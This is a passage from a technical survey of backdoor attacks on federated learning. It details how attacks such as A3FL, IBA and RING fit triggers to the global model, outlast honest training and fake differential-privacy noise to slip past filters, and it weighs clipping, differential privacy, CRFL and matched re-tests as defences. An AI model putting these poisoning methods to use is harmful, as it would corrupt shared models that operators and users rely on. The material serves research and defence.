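| Clipping | 661 | 229 | 112 | 133 |
| Clipping and noise | 150 | 68 | 47 | No figure |
| Clipping and Krum | 72 | Failed | 53 | 57 |
| Clipping and FLAME | 102 | Failed | 30 | 17 |

Anticipate, a 2022 attack, accounts for the honest clients' likely future updates. Adding noise to clipping shortened the lifespan of Chameleon's backdoor by more than three-quarters, and Krum and FLAME shortened it further. Dai and Li acknowledge that they designed Chameleon to last, not to get past advanced defences.

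Neurotoxin did slightly worse than the plain attack under clipping alone, although Zhang and colleagues had found that it extended the backdoor's lifespan on CIFAR-100 from 943 rounds to 1,723. A lifespan is hard to interpret without the details of the experiment, and these two experiments differed. The two groups used different backdoors, and Zhang and colleagues divided the data among ten times as many clients, so each honest client had fewer images with which to correct the model.

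Chameleon's advantage also varied with the data. When Dai and Li made the clients' data moderately more uneven, its lifespan fell from 661 to 261, while Neurotoxin's rose from 112 to 230. A deeper network shortened the life of the striped-wall backdoor for every attack they compared. ASR stayed above 40 per cent for 567 rounds instead of 1,120 with Chameleon, and for 7 instead of 221 with Neurotoxin. Larger models therefore do not always hold backdoors longer, although the GPT-2 result had suggested that they do.

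### A3FL: a trigger that survives unlearning

Neurotoxin and Chameleon train the model to recognise a trigger that the attacker has already chosen. An attacker can also adjust the trigger to suit the model. If the trigger is a small square in the corner of a picture, the attacker searches for the colours that push the model most strongly towards the target label.

Earlier attacks of this type computed the trigger on a malicious client's local model, but the server then averages that model with others and honest clients keep changing the result. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, therefore look for a trigger that would still work if the model changed in the most unhelpful way. They assume that the server knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. If $w_t$ is the current global model and $w'_t$ is a copy trained to give the correct label despite the trigger, the attacker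 chooses

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x \oplus \delta,\ \tilde{y};\ w_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(x \oplus \delta,\ \tilde{y};\ w'_t)\big]$$

Here $x \oplus \delta$ is a picture $x$ with the trigger $\delta$ stamped on it, $\tilde{y}$ is the attacker's label, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model is from giving that label. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second model counts. The average is over the malicious client's own pictures.

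The client alternates between improving the trigger and training the copy to ignore it. It then stamps the finished trigger on a quarter of its pictures, gives them the chosen label, trains normally and returns the update.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the server picked 10 of 100 clients at random in each round. The attack ran from round 1,900 to round 2,000, when the model had nearly finished learning. With a norm bound of 1 and a single malicious client, A3FL reached an ASR of 99.75 per cent, while none of four rival attacks exceeded 13.9 per cent. The server would pick that client about 10 times in 100 rounds, whereas the plain attack on Reddit needed 40 malicious updates to reach full success, though on a different task.

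A3FL also worked against robust aggregation and was the only attack to exceed 80 per cent success against the coordinate-wise median. That defence reduced main-task accuracy to about 66 per cent even without an attacker. When the data was very uneven, a single malicious client reached only a little over 60 per cent under clipping, probably because its pictures represented the other clients' data poorly. Attacks with only one or two malicious clients were also weaker when they began in the first round, because the model was still changing rapidly.

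With five malicious clients and clipping in use, the backdoor's ASR was still above 80 per cent 1,000 rounds after the attack ended, while the other backdoors soon fell below 50 per cent. Against the robust learning rate defence, its ASR was 62.4 per cent after 1,000 rounds, whereas the others had fallen below 50 per cent within 150 rounds.

Most of this durability came from fitting the trigger to the global model, and the imagined unlearning added less than the design suggests. In a test with 20 malicious clients and no defence, Zhang, Jia and colleagues compared the full attack with a version that optimised the trigger against the current model only. After 500 rounds, ASR was 97.7 per cent for the full attack and 93.4 per cent for the simpler one. After 1,000 rounds, their table gives 84.7 and 69.0 per cent. (Their text gives 86.7 per cent for the full attack, but the difference it reports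 matches the table.)

### IBA: a different faint pattern for each picture

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *IBA*, replace the single trigger with a generator, a small network that computes a faint pattern for each picture. The altered picture is

$$T(x) = x + G(x), \qquad |G(x)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ at every pixel}$$

where $G$ is the generator and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to any pixel. The attack, whose name stands for Irreversible Backdoor Attack, has two phases. In the first, the malicious client trains the generator to fool its local model but returns an ordinary, unpoisoned update. Once the generator succeeds on 85 per cent of pictures, the client begins training the model on ordinary and altered pictures together. It gradually lowers $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.05 to make the pattern fainter, and retrains the generator from time to time as the global model changes.

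The client can also use PGD to keep its model close to the global one, or restrict its changes to parameters that ordinary training rarely uses, as in Neurotoxin. In the tests below, one malicious client took part in every tenth round, and the server sampled 10 of 200 clients each time. The figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | ASR, IBA alone | ASR, IBA with PGD | Main-task accuracy, IBA alone |
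|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Norm clipping | 95.1 | 98.7 | 84.6 |
| RFA | 98.0 | 96.7 | 82.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 79.5 | 97.2 | 82.4 |
| FoolsGold | 76.5 | 76.8 | 84.9 |
| Robust learning rate | 63.9 | 65.1 | 83.9 |
| Krum | 27.1 | 50.3 | 81.7 |

ASR was higher with clipping than with no defence. Krum and the robust learning rate did better. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues doubt that these two defences are practical, because they can reduce main-task accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the robust learning rate reduced it by only 0.4 percentage points. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy by 9 points and held IBA alone to an ASR of 12.6 per cent.

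The IBA paper compares the durability of its backdoor with that of DBA, which divides the trigger among several malicious clients. After 250 rounds without an attacker, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 87.5 to 83.2 per cent for IBA and from 69.6 to 42.6 per cent for DBA. The paper does not state that clipping or any other defence was on, so the test shows that IBA withstands honest training, but not that it withstands honest training combined with clipping. IBA also used the Neurotoxin-style restriction, so its advantage may not come from the trigger generator alone.

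### Why a fitted trigger needs only a small update

A model with two classes shows why clipping removes so little. Suppose it adds up the pixel values $x$ with weights $w$ and gives the attacker's label when the total $w \cdot x$ is positive. An ordinary picture scores $-m$, where $m$ is the margin. Stamping a trigger $\delta$ on it adds $w \cdot \delta$ to the score. If the attacker also changes the weights by $u$, the trigger contributes a further $u \cdot \delta$, which can be no larger than $\lVert u \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$. Ignoring the effect of $u$ on the picture itself, the attacker needs

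$$\lVert u \rVert \ge \frac{m - w \cdot \delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

Suppose the margin is 4 and the trigger has length 2. If the model does not respond to a fixed trigger, $w \cdot \delta = 0$ and the weights have to move by at least 2. A trigger fitted to the weights might have $w \cdot \delta = 3.5$, in which case the weights need to move by only 0.25.

Under the A3FL conditions, with a norm bound of 1 and ten clients per round, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.1 each time it takes part. Ten appearances move it by at most 1 in total, which is too little for the fixed trigger, while the trigger optimised against the model needs three appearances. Clipping restricts both attackers equally, but the optimised trigger requires a much smaller change to the model.

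The same reasoning helps explain why backdoors with fitted triggers last. A fitted trigger depends on features that the model already uses for ordinary pictures, and honest training has to preserve those features to keep the model accurate. Neurotoxin instead makes a backdoor last by placing it in parameters that honest training changes little.

The first phase of IBA supports this account, since the generator can fool a model that the attacker has not yet poisoned. For most pictures, $w \cdot \delta$ already exceeds the margin without any update, so researchers dispute whether such a trigger is a backdoor. In the A3FL experiments, removing the imagined unlearning barely changed ASR under clipping, so fitting the trigger to the current model was enough.

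But not every optimised trigger has this advantage, as two of the four attacks that stayed below 14 per cent under clipping also optimised their triggers. One, by Fang and Chen, aimed to make the altered picture look as different as possible to the model. The other, CerP, kept the malicious model so close to the global one that it weakened the backdoor.

An update also does not look honest just because the backdoor needs only a small change to the model. In tests by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, Krum chose updates from fixed-trigger attackers more often than updates from attackers who optimised their triggers. A3FL, which optimises its trigger, still succeeded because its ASR rose to 100 per cent soon after Krum accepted one of its updates.

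*BackDFL* (2026) compares attacks more widely, in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange models without a central server. IBA reached an ASR of at least 50 per cent in 75 per cent of the combinations of defence, dataset and data split, compared with 35 per cent for A3FL and 21 per cent for Neurotoxin. On CIFAR-10, IBA's ASR exceeded 67 per cent against every defence, but on GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset, six defences kept it below 10 per cent when clients had similar data.

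*BackDFL* attributes this difference to smaller margins between classes in CIFAR-10, which fits the formula above. But margins cannot be the whole explanation, because IBA's ASR against Multi-Krum on the traffic signs rose from 4.6 per cent when clients had similar data to 84.1 per cent when their data differed.

### Durability tests from 2025 and 2026

Later attacks optimise the trigger and also try to make the backdoor last. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* removed all malicious clients after 400 rounds of training on uneven CIFAR-10 data. The server used FLAME, which includes clipping. ASR stayed high for the paper's optimised trigger but gradually declined for Neurotoxin and a plain fixed trigger.

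*DOPA* (2025) reports that an attack from a single client kept ASR close to 100 per cent over 2,000 rounds against FoolsGold and RFA, and remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds against the trimmed mean. The inventors of an attack usually also choose the settings and write the code for its rivals, so re-tests such as those by Dao and colleagues are an important check on such results.

The usual 50 per cent threshold for lifespan can also miss a weaker backdoor that remains. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of surveillance systems, found that ASR above 40 per cent decayed quickly after the attack but lower levels persisted for hundreds of rounds. In the most durable case, ASR had not settled below 20 per cent after 919 rounds. How serious that is depends on how often an unattacked model would give the same answer by mistake.

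### What the attacker needs

Neurotoxin, Chameleon and IBA require control of the client's training, because the attacker must block some parameter changes, replace the training objective or hold the model near the global one. In A3FL, however, the client reads the global model, computes a trigger and then trains normally on poisoned images, so an attacker who could inspect the model and alter the data might not have to change the training code.

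Neurotoxin also requires the change in the global model from the previous round. A device that receives the model only when the server selects it cannot compute this change from a single copy. If the server samples 10 of 8,000 devices per round, a device selected in one round has a 1 in 800 chance of being selected in the next. IBA avoids this problem by estimating the important parameters from the attacker's own clean data.

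Optimising a trigger takes computing time. An A3FL client makes 40 passes to optimise the trigger, compared with two for ordinary local training, and each trigger step uses both the current model and the copy that is learning to ignore the trigger. An attacker could move this work to a faster machine, but would have to finish it before the server stopped accepting updates for the round.

When several malicious clients take part in the same A3FL round, one computes the trigger and the others use it, so they have to communicate during the round. An attacker with only one client avoids this but has to wait longer between the rounds it takes part in.

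Backdoors that rely on an added trigger require the attacker to alter the input when the model is in use. A fixed square could be a sticker on a real object, but with IBA the attacker must run the generator on each picture and change its pixels before the model receives it. Semantic and edge-case backdoors do not require the attacker to alter the input.

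## Differential privacy and certified bounds as defences

Clipping with a little noise weakened many backdoors in tests, but those results do not show how well the defence will work against a new attack. With enough noise, the operator can prove a limit on the attacker's influence that holds whatever the attacker sends. The proof uses differential privacy, which researchers designed to hide whether any one person's data went into a calculation. If training would probably have produced much the same model without a given client, that client had little influence, whether it was honest or malicious.

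### The guarantee for one client

Let $A(D)$ be the model that a randomised training procedure produces from the data $D$. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if

$$\Pr[A(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in E] + \delta$$

for every set $E$ of possible models and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. In user-level differential privacy, the unit is everything one client holds. In the record-level version, it is a single example, which is much less use against an attacker who can alter all of a client's examples.

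In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise. As Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, describe the standard user-level method, the server clips each update to a bound $M$, adds up the $n$ clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise and divides by $n$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{clip}(\Delta_i, M) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, z^2M^2)\Big)$$

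The number $z$ sets the amount of noise. This procedure is the one Sun and colleagues called weak differential privacy, except that it adds more noise and tracks the total $\varepsilon$ over all rounds. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending anything, so it does not have to trust the server.

To apply the definition to a backdoor, let $E$ be the set of models that give the attacker's label on a certain trigger input. If training without the attacker produces such a model with probability $p_0$, then training with one malicious client does so with probability

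$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta$$

Averaging over all trigger inputs gives the same bound for the expected ASR. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 20. If an honestly trained model gives the attacker's label on 0.5 per cent of trigger inputs, one attacker can raise the expected ASR to at most about 10 per cent. If that rate is 5 per cent, the bound is 100 per cent, and applying the definition to the models outside $E$ lowers it only to about 95 per cent.

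### Several attackers

For $k$ malicious clients, the bound applies $k$ times, so the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and the $\delta$ term also grows. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the factor is about 20 for one attacker, 400 for two and 8,100 for three. The table shows the highest expected ASR the bound allows, ignoring $\delta$, when an honest model gives the attacker's label on 0.1 per cent of trigger inputs.

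| $\varepsilon$ | 1 attacker | 3 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.45% | 15% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 2.0% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The operator would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00003 to hold the factor at 20 against 100,000 compromised phones, or 1 per cent of the system Sun and colleagues considered.

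Xie, Li and colleagues use the group bound to certify the model's predictions. Suppose that, averaged over possible training runs, the model gives confidence $a$ to the right class and $b$ to the runner-up. With $k$ attackers, $a$ can fall by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and $b$ can rise by the same factor. Ignoring $\delta$ again, the right class therefore stays ahead as long as

$$\frac{a}{b} > e^{2k\varepsilon}$$

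For a single attacker, this requires a ratio of about 400 with $\varepsilon = 3$, but only 2.7 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Stronger privacy lowers the required ratio, but the extra noise also makes the model less sure of the right class. In their experiments on images and tweets, moderately strong privacy increased the number of certified predictions, but very strong privacy reduced it. The certificate also tolerated fewer attackers when the data was uneven, because the models were less accurate.

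### Why the attacker's attendance matters

The total $\varepsilon$ depends on how often a client takes part, and the usual calculation assumes that the server samples clients at random. Clipping limits the attacker to moving the average by at most $M/n$ in its chosen direction each time it takes part. The noise moves the average along that direction by about $zM/n$ per round, forwards or backwards at random, so over 300 rounds it adds up to about $\sqrt{300}\,zM/n \approx 17zM/n$.

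Suppose $z = 1$ and the server samples 24 of 2,400 clients per round. A single attacker takes part about three times in 300 rounds, and the noise hides its steps. If the experimenter puts an attacker in every round, it takes 300 steps, which the noise no longer hides. An $\varepsilon$ calculated for random sampling does not apply to that attacker.

The same noise also hinders honest training, but sampling more clients per round reduces the effect because the server divides the noise by the number of clients sampled, $n$. For $M = 5$ and $z = 1$, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.21 with 24 clients per round and 0.002 with 2,400.

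### What the noise achieves in tests

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, compared both kinds of differential privacy with the defences of Sun and colleagues. For EMNIST, they used 2,400 clients and sampled 24 of them (1 per cent) in each round. For 300 rounds, one of the 24 was malicious. They describe this as a reproduction of the 2019 setting, but they used a different number of clients and a different backdoor. Their attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of its pictures white and labelled them all as 0.

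| Defence | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Norm clipping, bound of 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Norm clipping, bound of 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Weak differential privacy, bound of 5 | 16% | About 90% |
| Local differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | 47% | 82% |
| Local differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 10% | 62% or 69% |
| Central differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38% | 83% |
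| Central differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6% | 78% |

On this task, norm clipping alone defended against the backdoor nearly as well as differential privacy, which mainly added protection of the clients' privacy. Clipping with a bound of 3 cut ASR to 7 per cent and lowered accuracy by about 2 points, whereas central differential privacy cut ASR to 6 per cent and lowered accuracy by 14 points. The paper's summary concludes that differential privacy defends better with a limited loss of accuracy, but it compares ASRs of 6 and 10 per cent under differential privacy with the 37 per cent that clipping reached under a looser bound. The paper gives both accuracy figures for local differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 3$.

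Central differential privacy had a clearer advantage on Reddit posts, where the attacker wanted the model to complete "people in London are" with "aggressive" and had similar targets for two other sentences. ASR across the three sentences was 60 to 70 per cent with norm clipping and 39 to 50 per cent with central differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1.2$. Accuracy at predicting ordinary words fell from about 20 to 16 per cent.

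These ASRs are too high for the bound to have applied. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the factor is 3.3, so an ASR of 39 per cent would require an honest model to choose the attacker's word about 12 per cent of the time, which is unlikely for such sentences. The probable reason is that Naseri and colleagues again put an attacker in every round but calculated $\varepsilon$ assuming random sampling.

Noise can also help when the formal guarantee is too weak to be useful. In another EMNIST test, all 100 clients took part in every round and 10 were malicious. Central differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 3$ reduced ASR from 67 to 20 per cent, although the group factor was $e^{30}$, about ten trillion. Main-task accuracy fell from 98 to 82 per cent.

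The results for local differential privacy depend on the attacker adding noise to its own updates, which it has no reason to do. When Naseri and colleagues let malicious clients skip the noise, ASR rose higher than with no defence. The noise in honest updates probably made them worse at correcting the backdoor. With 30 malicious clients out of 100 on EMNIST, main-task accuracy also fell from about 96 to 76 per cent.

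### CRFL: certifying one prediction at a time

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, designed a guarantee specifically for backdoors. Their method requires less noise than user-level differential privacy because it makes a narrower promise. It works as follows:

1. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual.
2. It clips the global model itself, rather than the updates, so that the list of parameters stays within a set length.
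3. It adds Gaussian noise to the model and sends it to the clients for the next round.
4. After the last round, it makes 1,000 copies of the final model, each with different noise, and classifies every input by majority vote.

For each input, the server then computes a radius. If the pattern that the attackers added to their training examples is shorter than this radius, the vote gives the same answer as it would have given without the attack. The length of a pattern is its Euclidean norm, as for updates. For $R$ identical attackers, the formula simplifies to

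$$\text{radius} \approx \frac{\sigma}{R\,L\,s}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the training noise, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the first and second classes, adjusted for sampling error. $L$ measures how strongly training responds to a change in an example. The attack's strength $s$ is the product of the attacker's weight in the average, its scaling factor, its number of training steps, its learning rate and the share of its examples that it poisons.

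Xie, Chen and colleagues present their radii as curves, but we can estimate typical values from the formula. In their MNIST test, one client out of 20 was malicious, poisoned 5 per cent of each batch and scaled its update by 10, which makes $s = 0.00075$. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $L \approx 4.1$, a vote of 70 to 10 per cent gives a radius of about 1.3. Even a unanimous vote gives only about 2.0, because 1,000 copies are too few to show that the true share is above 94 per cent.

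If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, so a radius of 2.0 covers up to four such pixels. The pattern in the tests had a length of 0.1, well within that radius. A white square of 8 by 8 pixels on a black background has a length of 8, which exceeds it. With five attackers instead of one, the maximum radius drops to about 0.4. With one attacker who scales its update by 100, it drops to about 0.2.

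The certificate also depends on conditions that a real attacker need not respect:

- The proof requires a convex loss function, which excludes ordinary neural networks. All the tests used logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.
- All the attackers strike together in a single round and train honestly afterwards. The paper suggests repeating the analysis for attacks at regular intervals, but does not test this.
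- The server has to assume a value for the number of attackers, their scaling factor and the share of examples they poison, all of which the attackers choose.
- The theorem can cover false labels, but the tests used a value of $L$ that covers only the change to the picture.

Edge-case backdoors are particularly hard to handle. The paper proposes treating them as a change to the whole image, but that change would be much larger than a small pattern.

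In theory, each clean round after the attack increases the radius, without limit if training continues forever. The radius did not grow in the experiments, which the paper attributes to numerical rounding. But the increase depends on the ratio of the clipping length to the noise. At 300 to 1, as in the MNIST test, the increase would be negligible over any realistic number of rounds. To make it significant, the server would have to add so much noise that the model became useless.

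In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen report a similar trade-off when they ran their own attack against CRFL. They found that the defence could stop the attack with enough noise for the radius to cover the trigger, but with a "huge sacrifice on accuracy".

A defence can be certified without adding noise. Xie, Li and colleagues describe a method by Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) that trains, for example, 500 global models on different subsets of clients and takes a majority vote. If 10 of 1,000 clients were malicious and each model used 10 clients chosen at random, about 90 per cent of the models would have no malicious client, so the attacker could change only close votes. The operator would have to run federated training 500 times.

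### When clients add the noise

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that when clients add noise to their updates, attackers can use it to hide from the server's filters, and they dispute the view that differential privacy makes federated training more robust to backdoors. They study record-level differential privacy that clients apply themselves, combined with six filters: DeepSight, Multi-Krum, FLAME, MESAS (which applies six statistical measures to the updates), FreqFed (which compares the updates' frequency components) and FLShield (in which clients vote on one another's updates).

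They begin with two simple attackers. One follows the rules and adds the noise, perhaps because it can poison the data on a device but cannot alter the privacy software. The noise weakens its backdoor but also makes its updates harder to detect. Without noise, malicious updates point in similar directions and stand apart from honest ones, but noise makes the angles and distances between all pairs of updates very similar, so filters discard honest and malicious updates almost indiscriminately.

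The other attacker adds no noise to its updates, which makes its backdoor stronger but lets some filters recognise the updates. Multi-Krum, however, favours these updates because they lie close together, while noise spreads the honest ones apart. In one test, Multi-Krum kept 98 per cent of the malicious updates and 42 per cent of the honest ones.

The paper's own attack, RING, combines the advantages of both. The malicious clients in a round each draw a random vector $z_j$ and share them, and each adds its own vector minus the group's average:

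$$\zeta_j = z_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k$$

Suppose three attackers draw 4, −1 and 3 as noise for some parameter. They subtract the average, 2, from each draw and add the results, 2, −3 and 1, to their updates. Each update looks noisy, but the additions sum to zero, so they cancel when the server averages the updates, and the backdoor remains. With $m$ attackers, the variance of this false noise is $(m-1)/m$ times that of the real noise, so with six attackers it is only a sixth smaller. The attackers do not need to know which filter the server uses.

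In the main MNIST test, the server selected 30 of 120 clients per round, and 6 of the 30 were malicious. Each malicious client stamped a white square on half its pictures. The table gives ASR for $\varepsilon = 5$, rounded to whole percentages.

| Filter | Attacker adds the noise | Attacker skips the noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 77% | 100% | 100% |
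| FLAME | 69% | 11% | 100% |
| MESAS | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82% | 92% | 100% |

Over four image and text datasets, RING's ASR averaged 90.3 per cent against the six filters, compared with 57.5 per cent for the attacker that added the noise and 51.9 per cent for the one that skipped it. Stronger privacy did not stop RING, whose ASR on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 1$ was still at least 98.9 per cent against every filter. With $\varepsilon = 10$, there was less noise to hide the attack, and Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed each kept ASR below 15 per cent. Weakening the clients' privacy may therefore make these filters work better.

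However, the attacker controlled a large share of the clients. RING needs at least two malicious clients in the same round. With exactly two, their false noise is equal and opposite, which is easy to spot, and MESAS reduced ASR to 3.9 per cent on MNIST. When the server picked clients at random, ASR exceeded 97 per cent with 20 per cent of clients malicious and ranged from 81 to 98 per cent with 10 per cent malicious. ASR was lower and less consistent with 5 per cent malicious (6 of 120 clients), when two or more of them would be in the same round only about 47 per cent of the time.

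These results do not contradict the user-level bound. A record-level guarantee limits the influence of one example, but each attacker here poisoned half of its data. If the 120 clients share MNIST's 60,000 training images equally, each attacker poisoned about 250 examples, and the group factor is $e^{250\varepsilon}$. The guarantee also does not cover a client that omits the noise or replaces it.

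The most direct defence against RING is to have the server add the noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that under central user-level differential privacy, clients add no noise for RING to imitate. Filters can then compare updates without noise, and the server's noise limits the effect of malicious updates that get past them. But clients have to trust the server with those updates, and the paper assumes that they do not fully trust it.

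Adding server noise on top of the clients' noise reduced RING's ASR on MNIST from 99.9 to 42.5 per cent, but main-task accuracy fell from 88.2 to 11.2 per cent, little better than guessing among ten digits. Honest updates carried both sets of noise, whereas RING's own noise had cancelled out. Discarding updates at random also reduced accuracy more than it improved protection. Li and colleagues estimate that a deadline of about six seconds could shut out attackers who need time to coordinate, but it would also exclude honest clients with slow devices or connections.

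## Repeating the attacks under matched conditions

Defences such as FLAME did well in their inventors' tests but much worse in later ones, partly because the later tests used stronger attackers. Since 2025, researchers have rerun the main attacks with the same code and settings, and several well-known results changed.

### Differences between the original experiments

Dao and colleagues compared the settings of earlier papers before building their benchmark, BackFed. The papers differ in how often the attackers take part, how long clients train and what share of their examples the attackers poison. The parameter that controls how unevenly the data is divided among clients ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 across these papers, with smaller values giving a more uneven split.

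Even ASR can measure different things. In Neurotoxin's image test, the attacker wants the model to mistake pictures from one class for another specific class. Most other attackers want the model to assign their chosen label to any picture that carries the trigger.

Few papers discuss whether the malicious clients hold the same data. In the papers that introduced model replacement, Neurotoxin and Chameleon, they all did. Dao and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon with shared and with separate data, and found that the success of both attacks depended on this choice. They suggest that attackers with different data change different parts of the model, and so together alter more of the parameters that honest clients use, which makes it easier for honest training to erase the backdoor. Shared data is a plausible assumption, since someone who had taken over many phones could copy one dataset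 to all of them.

The server's learning rate also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In these tests, a backdoor with a fixed trigger developed faster at a high rate but also faded faster once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, it developed slowly but lasted longer. Two papers that test the same attack at different rates can therefore report very different lifespans. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

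### Errors in the attack code

Dao and colleagues also examined other groups' published code and found that most attacks add the trigger at the wrong point, after the picture's pixel values have been rescaled. Software usually does this rescaling before a picture enters the network, often by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, black (0) becomes −2 and white (1) becomes 2. A real attacker changes the picture before this step, so no part of the trigger can be darker than black or brighter than white. Code that adds the trigger afterwards could use a value of 5, which corresponds to an original pixel value of 1.75, brighter than white.

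A3FL's code limits the values in poisoned pictures to between −2 and 2. Dao and colleagues call this range impossible, saying that normalised values must lie between 0 and 1. They report that correcting it made the attack significantly weaker, but give no figures. Their claim about the range is true if the software only divides by the maximum brightness. If it also subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, as in the example above, −2 to 2 is the correct range. In any case, A3FL still reached an ASR of 96.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 in the BackFed tests, so the range cannot explain most of its success there.

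The other two errors are easier to interpret. 3DFed tests its attack against a version of DeepSight that miscalculates the distances used to group clients. This error made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates, so 3DFed's success is little evidence of how the attack would fare against the real defence. The Neurotoxin code trains and tests the backdoor on the same examples, so a high ASR could mean that the model memorised those examples rather than learned a trigger that works on new ones.

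In a later version of the paper, listed for ICLR 2026, Dao and colleagues say such bugs artificially inflated the published results of several attacks. They add that most attacks take so long to train that a server could exclude them by setting a deadline, and that several popular methods achieved only limited performance under standard settings. The scores below come from the first version, from July 2025, in which they acknowledge that their own code may also contain errors.

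### The same conditions for every attack

The main BackFed tests used CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters with 62 classes. For CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues divided the pictures among 100 clients and sampled 10 per round. They first trained a ResNet-18 network for 2,000 rounds without attackers, until it reached 74 per cent accuracy. To test a defence, they applied it for another 300 rounds without attackers so that the model could adjust. The attack then lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 more without attackers.

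The attacker controlled 10 per cent of clients, and the server picked them at random like any other clients. With 10 malicious clients among 100, about two-thirds of rounds contain at least one, and the attacker sends about 300 updates in all. Each malicious client had its own data and poisoned 20 of every 64 examples. The attacker did not know which defence the server used. FEMNIST had 3,550 clients, 30 of whom took part in each round.

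The table gives ASR in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, for CIFAR-10 and then FEMNIST. In the first column of results, the attackers scaled up their updates and took part in only one round. In the others, they sent unscaled updates throughout the 300 rounds.

| Defence | Fixed trigger, one scaled round | Fixed trigger | Edge case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 / 87.6 | 58.2 / 65.2 | 46.6 / 91.6 | 96.9 / 60.1 | 100.0 / 97.6 |
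| Norm clipping | 0.0 / 0.5 | 48.9 / 66.9 | 46.8 / 93.8 | 90.0 / 64.7 | 100.0 / 98.0 |
| Krum | 75.8 / 0.6 | 5.1 / 0.2 | 32.5 / 96.5 | 31.9 / 3.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0 / 0.2 | 11.3 / 0.2 | 2.8 / 0.0 | 64.5 / 0.2 | 60.8 / 73.9 |

Norm clipping eliminated the scaled attack on both datasets, as Sun and colleagues would have predicted, but hardly affected unscaled attacks. It helped mainly against the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, shortening its life from 263 rounds to 127. A3FL and IBA were still above 50 per cent when the experiment ended, with or without clipping.

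The edge-case results support Wang and colleagues in one respect, since clipping made no difference to ASR on either dataset. But the attack was much stronger on handwriting (FEMNIST) than on photographs (CIFAR-10). Dao and colleagues remark that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than fixed triggers. This was true on FEMNIST without a defence, where the edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds and the fixed trigger 48. On CIFAR-10, their tables list a lifespan of zero for the edge-case backdoor and 263 rounds for the fixed trigger. The lifespan is zero because the edge-case backdoor was, on average, already below the 50 per cent threshold before the attack ended.

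A3FL lost its advantage on FEMNIST, where it did slightly worse than a plain fixed trigger. FEMNIST pictures are small and grey, which leaves the attacker less room to optimise a trigger, but IBA still reached 97.6 per cent.

Krum did well against fixed triggers in the long attack. When the attackers scaled up their updates, it stopped the attack on FEMNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates on CIFAR-10 lay far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum chose from among them. There were ten malicious clients and each round had ten places, so the attackers may have outnumbered the honest clients, in which case Krum could not have worked.

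The robust learning rate seems to be the only defence in the table that affects IBA, but its low averages are misleading. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor's ASR averaged 2.8 per cent at the end of the attack, yet in the same results it was above 50 per cent for 133 rounds after the attack stopped. The backdoor was therefore still present, and its ASR was fluctuating widely.

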